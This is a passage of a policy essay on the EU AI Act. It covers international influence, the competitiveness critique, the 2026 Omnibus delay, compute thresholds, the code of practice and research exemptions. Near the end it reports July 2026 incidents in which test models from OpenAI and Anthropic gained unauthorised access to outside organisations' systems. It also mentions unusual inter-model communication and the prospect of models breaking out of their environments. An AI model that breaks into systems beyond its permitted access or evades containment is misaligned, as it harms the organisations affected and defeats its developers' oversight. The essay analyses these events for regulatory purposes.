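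South Korea has gone furthest, passing an AI Basic Act in December 2024 that took effect in January 2026. The law uses the EU's language of risk and transparency but does not require an outside audit before sale. Fines are capped at 30 million won (about €21,000 at the rate CEPA used), a tiny fraction of the EU's maximum. The law also provides tax breaks and research funds for Korean companies.

Brazil's bill is closer to the European model but has not become law. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024 after almost 200 amendments (Brasil de Fato, 2024). It grades AI systems by their effects on human life and fundamental rights. In June 2026 the president of the Chamber of Deputies, Hugo Motta, put off the vote, saying that the Chamber was still drafting its text and first needed to reach an understanding with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda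 acordo com Senado*). The vote was then postponed until after the October elections (Startupi, 2026, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*). On 5 November the bill was still in the Chamber (Caldero, 2026, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*). It would also require AI developers to pay copyright holders, a duty the EU's Act does not contain.

Canada no longer belongs on the list because its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in 2022, lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

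Schwab and colleagues offer the most systematic evidence. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers read laws, guidance, strategies and bills from twenty jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models. They looked for provisions on general-purpose AI that covered assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, or reporting serious incidents. They also recorded where they had searched and found nothing, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

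The sample of twenty jurisdictions includes the EU, France and Germany, so seventeen are outside the Union. Across all twenty, the researchers found 101 relevant instruments, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. Only the EU had binding rules for AI in general in all four areas. Some binding rules elsewhere covered a single sector, such as Brazil's rules for its courts. South Korea was the only other jurisdiction to place binding duties on providers of general-purpose models on its own initiative. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would require providers to assess risks, but no legislature had passed them.

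These numbers measure how much regulation exists, not where a government got its ideas. They also leave out most of what the Act requires of high-risk systems. The researchers chose the sample deliberately, so it does not represent the world, and it excludes Vietnam, which passed a risk-based AI law in December 2025. The researchers also built their framework partly from the EU's own Act, which helps explain why the EU covers the framework most fully.

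Even so, the survey fits Crum's description better than Bradford's. Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions define general-purpose AI or a related class such as generative AI, but only the EU and South Korea also use technical thresholds and official designation to decide which models the rules cover. The EU has influenced Switzerland in a different way. Switzerland has almost no rules of its own on general-purpose AI, and an expert consulted for the survey put this down to reliance on the reach of the EU's Act.

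Nobody can yet say whether companies are applying the high-risk rules worldwide, because those rules do not yet apply in Europe.

### The case against the rules

The most influential criticism came from Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, whom the Commission had asked to explain Europe's weak growth. In *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), he wrote that only four of the world's fifty largest technology companies were European and that about 70 per cent of foundational AI models since 2017 had come from the United States. He counted around 100 technology-focused EU laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He argued that overlaps between the GDPR and the AI Act made it harder for European firms to build and train AI. In September 2025 he called for a pause in the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were better understood.

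Companies had already made similar demands. In June 2023 more than 150 executives, from firms such as Siemens, Renault and Airbus, warned that the Parliament's version of the AI Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman answered that there would be no pause and no grace period, but the Commission proposed a delay four months later.

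The US government also applied pressure. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. In August, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies.

The best measurements of what strict digital rules cost come from the GDPR. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found that about a third of the apps available in Google's app store disappeared after the law took effect, while the number of new ones fell by half. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, estimated that the GDPR raised the cost of data for European firms by about 20 per cent. Some of the lost apps may have been intrusive ones that the law was meant to discourage,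 but these are still real economic costs. The findings do not transfer directly to the AI Act, because the GDPR affects almost every company that handles personal data, whereas the Act's heavier duties fall on a small part of the market.

Only estimates exist for the cost of complying with the Act itself. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission expected a provider to spend €6,000–7,000 on meeting the requirements for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, and another €3,000–7,500 on checking that it had met them, or about 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value in total. A supporting study led by the Brussels think tank CEPS put the cost of a new quality-management system at €193,000–330,000, plus about €71,000 a year. The burden is heaviest on start-ups, the firms Europe most wants to grow, because they may not have such a system, while large manufacturers usually do.

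Writing for CEPA, Bologa overstates this complaint. She says start-ups must pay auditors before launching any code, but providers of most systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, including recruitment tools, assess their own systems. Her warning that capital and talent may leave Europe is plausible, but she gives no figures to support it.

### Bradford's answer

Bradford replied to the critics in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), arguing that other weaknesses explain Europe's lag better than its digital laws do. Start-ups that expand across the Union still face different languages and national laws. Europe's capital markets are shallow, so growing companies struggle to raise money. Harsh bankruptcy laws discourage founders from taking risks, and the United States has been better at attracting skilled immigrants.

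Draghi's own report supports much of this. He, too, blamed fragmented markets and scarce finance, and put the EU's share of global venture capital raised at 5 per cent, against 52 per cent for the United States. The timing also supports Bradford's argument, since the AI Act cannot have caused an investment gap that existed before the Commission proposed it. The Commission estimated that in 2016, two years before the GDPR applied, private investment in AI was already several times higher in North America than in Europe.

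It could still widen that gap. Bradford's argument concerns the main causes of the lag, but a secondary cause can also matter, particularly if it makes the others worse. A fixed cost of €200,000 is a heavier burden for a start-up with little capital than for a well-funded one. If Bradford is right, though, removing the rules would help less than the company letters imply, because the start-up would still lack investors and a unified market.

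The Act's defenders also lack evidence. The Commission said that trust would increase the use of AI, and the Act's high-risk rules were the main means of earning that trust. Those rules have never applied, so nobody has been able to test whether they make employers or patients more willing to use AI.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III would have begun. Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Commission had proposed that the duties start once standards were ready, and by these dates at the latest. Parliament and the Council fixed the dates instead, which gives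 companies more certainty.

The official reason is that the supporting framework was not ready. European standards bodies had missed their original deadline of April 2025, and many countries were slow to set up their authorities. Without standards, a company must work out what "sufficiently representative" data means, and it cannot rely on a presumption that it has complied. In the recitals, the European Union describes the resulting burden as "heavier than expected" but gives no figure. The explanation is reasonable, but the Commission was partly at fault, because it could have written specifications itself and the recitals list those among the things that came late.

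The amendments also reduce some duties permanently:

- Machinery leaves the Act's main regime. The Commission must write corresponding AI requirements into the separate law on machinery by August 2028.
- Companies must support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it.
- All small and medium-sized firms may use a simplified quality-management system, an option that only the smallest had before. This answers part of the complaint about fixed costs.
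- Where another product law protects people equally well, the Commission may limit the Act's overlapping requirements.

In November 2025, 127 civil-society organisations and trade unions called the Commission's wider digital package, which also covered the GDPR, the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. They said the Commission was using simplification to weaken protections that legislators had only just agreed. One proposal would have let providers skip registration for systems used in areas the AI Act lists as high-risk if the providers themselves judged the systems not to be high-risk. Outsiders would then have had difficulty finding out who was using the exemption. The EU's data-protection authorities also opposed this change, and legislators kept the registration requirement but reduced the details providers must submit.

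The delay also lets more systems qualify for an exemption. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. Under the amended text, one unit sold before the deadline is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A company that first sells its recruitment tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the unchanged version to private employers without ever meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Because software changes often, the exemption may not last long in practice, but it gives providers a reason to launch early and avoid major redesigns.

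Legislators made the Act stricter in one area by adding bans on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images. Under the amended text, these apply from 2 December 2026. They cover tools built for the purpose, and also general image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from them and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this.

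The postponement weakens both forms of the Brussels effect. Companies do not need an EU-compliant recruitment tool for Europe until December 2027, so they have no such version to sell elsewhere. Brazilian legislators are considering a model whose central part the EU itself has not yet tried. The reasons for the delay also cast doubt on the EU's regulatory capacity, one of Bradford's conditions for the effect. Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues discuss, holds that rules of this kind once spread because few people paid attention to them, and that this is no longer so now that Washington treats control over AI as a strategic matter. South Korea's lighter law took effect almost two years before the EU's high-risk duties are due to begin, so other governments may be able to learn from Korea's experience first.

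## Whether the rules reach the most capable models, 2022 to 2026

In the Commission's 2021 proposal, a developer's duties depended on what its AI system was for, such as ranking job applicants. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, has no single purpose. It can write a cover letter, rank applicants, or look for weaknesses in a company's network. Under the proposal, the model's developer would have had few duties unless it sold the model for a listed use. A small firm that built a recruitment tool on the model would have been responsible for training data it had never seen.

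### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, had been asking legislators since 2021 to cover general-purpose AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and according to Smuha, the EU decided to act because such tools spread rapidly. In June 2023 the Parliament proposed duties for the developers of what it called foundation models, regardless of how customers used the models.

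France, Germany and Italy objected in November 2023, when the negotiations were almost over. In a joint paper they argued that the Act should regulate applications of AI and leave the underlying models to "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", at first without penalties. France and Germany did not want to burden their promising developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The paper's argument had some force, since most harm occurs when somebody uses a model. But a firm that buys access to a model has to rely on the developer to inspect its training and repair its faults.

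The December 2023 compromise gives every provider of a general-purpose model some documentation duties and requires providers of the most capable models to manage the risks as well. The three governments got the code they wanted, but it serves as a way to comply with binding law.

### Two tiers of duties

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many products. The European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out what all providers of such models must do:

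- keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation, and give it to the authorities on request
- tell firms that build on the model what it can and cannot do
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers that publicly release a model and its parameters under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

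A model belongs to the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations such as additions or multiplications). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as upper-tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel.

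A rule of thumb shows what the number means. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of a word in the training data). Two of the six go into making a prediction, and four into working out how to correct it. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, the calculation is:

6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion = 9 × 10^24

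That is just below the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.02 × 10^25, just above it. The computation used for later fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data also counts. Developers choose the model size and the amount of data in advance, so they usually know before training ends whether they will exceed the threshold.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page lists four further duties for providers in the upper tier. They must test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay; and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The recitals' examples of systemic risk include discrimination, disinformation, help with biological weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves, and loss of control over a model that does not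 follow human intent. Five years earlier, many of the Commission's experts had dismissed some long-term risks of this kind as unrealistic.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Models that were on the market before then have until 2 August 2027.

### The code of practice

Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough. A code of practice fills in the detail. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted the code, and the Commission endorsed it in 2025. It has three parts, on transparency, copyright and safety, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show the Commission by other means that it complies with the Act.

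The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory writes a framework that explains how it will measure risks and how much risk it will accept. It then examines at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The signatory must normally involve outside evaluators. Deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two days, for severe disruption of critical infrastructure, to fifteen days.

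The central commitment, quoted in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), is that signatories develop, release or use a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. They explain their reasoning to the AI Office in a report on each model. The report must also describe how the provider has used the model to develop or oversee other models, and outline how it plans to improve the model over the next six months. The drafters wanted this information because they considered the ability to automate AI research a source of systemic risk. If models train their successors, capabilities could grow faster than people can check them.

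Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, reports that most leading Western developers except Meta signed the code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral accepted all of it, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta said that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

### The case that this is too weak

Some critics doubt that counting operations identifies the dangerous models. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Suppose the developer in the example above halves the model to 50 billion parameters but keeps it just as capable by using better data. The total falls to 4.5 × 10^24 operations, well under the threshold. The count also leaves out the computation a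 model uses after training, when it works through a hard problem at length.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler replied to such doubts by defending the threshold as a first filter that regulators can apply easily and early, though they agreed that it should not be the only test. The legislators took much the same view, calling computation "one of the relevant approximations" of capability. The European Commission points to its power to designate further models by their test results, number of users or access to tools. It must also update the threshold when technology makes that necessary, though the figure was still 10^25 in July 2026. Hooker's objection matters most for small, efficient models. It does little to explain how the largest developers' best models could escape the rules, because those models are far above the threshold.

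A more serious weakness is that providers largely judge themselves. The legal commentator Zhang Ying, in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), argues that a company's review of its own conduct cannot replace legal accountability. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) discusses the Act's product-safety approach alongside recent warnings from inside the industry. In one, Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, said the company was not on track to reduce the risk of a catastrophic loss of control to an acceptable level. OpenAI has signed a code under which it may continue only if it finds its risks acceptable. Its board member and its management could sincerely disagree about whether they are, and under the code the company's own determination comes first.

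The drafters rely on the outside evaluator and the report the AI Office receives as safeguards. How well this works depends on whether the Office can challenge what it reads. Bertuzzi notes that the Office has limited resources and competes with private firms for specialists. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, spoke of its "lack of capacities". The Commission has tried to make up for this with outside help. Its statement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, a lead scientific adviser from Oxford, and a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies.

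The penalties are also lower than those for the Act's banned practices. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum as 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million for failing to test whether its model helps people make biological weapons. An employer with the same turnover that used software to read its workers' emotions could pay 7 per cent, or €1.4 billion. But the Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market, which could cost a large developer more than the fine.

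### The incidents of summer 2026

The remaining criticism is that product-safety law applies from the moment of sale, but a highly capable model can do damage before anyone sells it. Two companies disclosed such cases in July 2026. OpenAI said that models under test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during the company's own tests.

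Both companies had signed the code, and both events involved two of the dangers it names, cyber offence and loss of control. Zhang adds that OpenAI's staff noticed unusual communication between models in May and let the training continue. If that is right, the company's own risk management should have caught the warning.

On 31 July, Commission officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Reuters). The Commission's enforcement powers took effect two days later. It can now demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines. Stan notes that refusing an information request is itself punishable. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, echoed the language of the 2019 guidelines when she called enforcement a step towards AI that people "can understand and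 trust" (Fortune, 2026).

The Commission had already shown that it meant to use the powers. Anthropic had been slow to give EU institutions access to Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. A Commission spokesman told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the Commission would ensure access from August if needed.

According to Zhang, Virkkunen confirmed on 29 August that the AI Office had sent its first information requests, about systemic risk, and more than 30 providers received them. The requests about the summer's incidents came in October. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Virkkunen said that the Office was asking about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question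 was whether providers run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

Not everyone wants the Office to concentrate on such cases. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights organisation, told Bertuzzi that enforcement should not be "headline-driven" and should also cover fundamental rights. Her concern follows from the Act's definition of systemic risk, which includes harm to those rights, and from the shortage of staff. A discriminatory model may harm far more people than an escaped one without ever making the news. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the Parliament, worried instead that the US government would treat enforcement as an attack on American business.

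### Whether the Act covers a test

The strongest defence available to the two companies is that the Act does not apply to research. It contains three relevant exclusions:

- Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that somebody develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development.
- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service.
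- The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before their release.

Zhang sees a structural gap in these provisions taken together, because the duties begin when a provider places a model on the market, and a laboratory may never do that with its most capable one. Wernick and Meding (2026), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, likewise find that Article 2(8) seems to protect companies' internal development, provided the product complies when it goes on sale. Such a rule makes sense because developers need to experiment with unfinished products, and nobody expects a toy maker to certify every prototype. Unlike a toy prototype, however, an AI model could get out of the laboratory by itself before its developer releases it.

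In *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues that the Act can cover models used only inside the company that developed them. The Act applies when a provider puts a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". One recital treats a model as being on the market once its developer has built it into its own system and put that system into service. The same recital lifts the duties for some purely internal uses, but not for models with systemic risk, which should "always be subject" to them. On this reading, a company would trigger the Act if its staff used an unreleased model for their daily work. The exception for science would rarely help, because Pistillo takes "sole purpose" literally, and work on a commercial product has another purpose.

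This reading has weak points. It relies on a non-binding recital, and for models, as opposed to systems, Article 2 mentions only placing on the market. An American company would also need some link to the Union, such as European staff who use the model or its output. Pistillo himself calls the question open.

Article 2(8) has an exception of its own, for "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial outside the laboratory to gather data on how a system performs its intended purpose. Although the organisations that the models entered were real, an accidental escape from a test that was supposed to be closed does not fit that definition well.

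The Commission could also rely on Article 55, which requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development". Under the code, signatories must assess risks throughout a model's life, including before its release. If one of the models involved was on the European market, or reached it later, the Commission could argue that its provider had neglected this duty. This argument is harder to make for a model that was never released. Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that, according to OpenAI, an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role" in its incident.

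Much therefore depends on what OpenAI's staff were doing with that model. If they were already using it for ordinary work, Pistillo's argument applies and the Commission has a reasonable case, but if they were only testing it, the plain words of Article 2(8) favour the company. California avoided the problem by requiring large developers, in Senate Bill 53, to assess catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. Zhang notes that Illinois also names development as a trigger for regulation.

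Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which it could open that month or in January. People familiar with the matter said the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, and that the Commission also wanted to know whether the models had reached any organisation based in the EU. Stanciuc (2026) summarised that report on 6 December in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies". If the Commission imposes a fine, the companies can challenge it before the EU's Court of Justice, which could then decide how far the research exemption extends.
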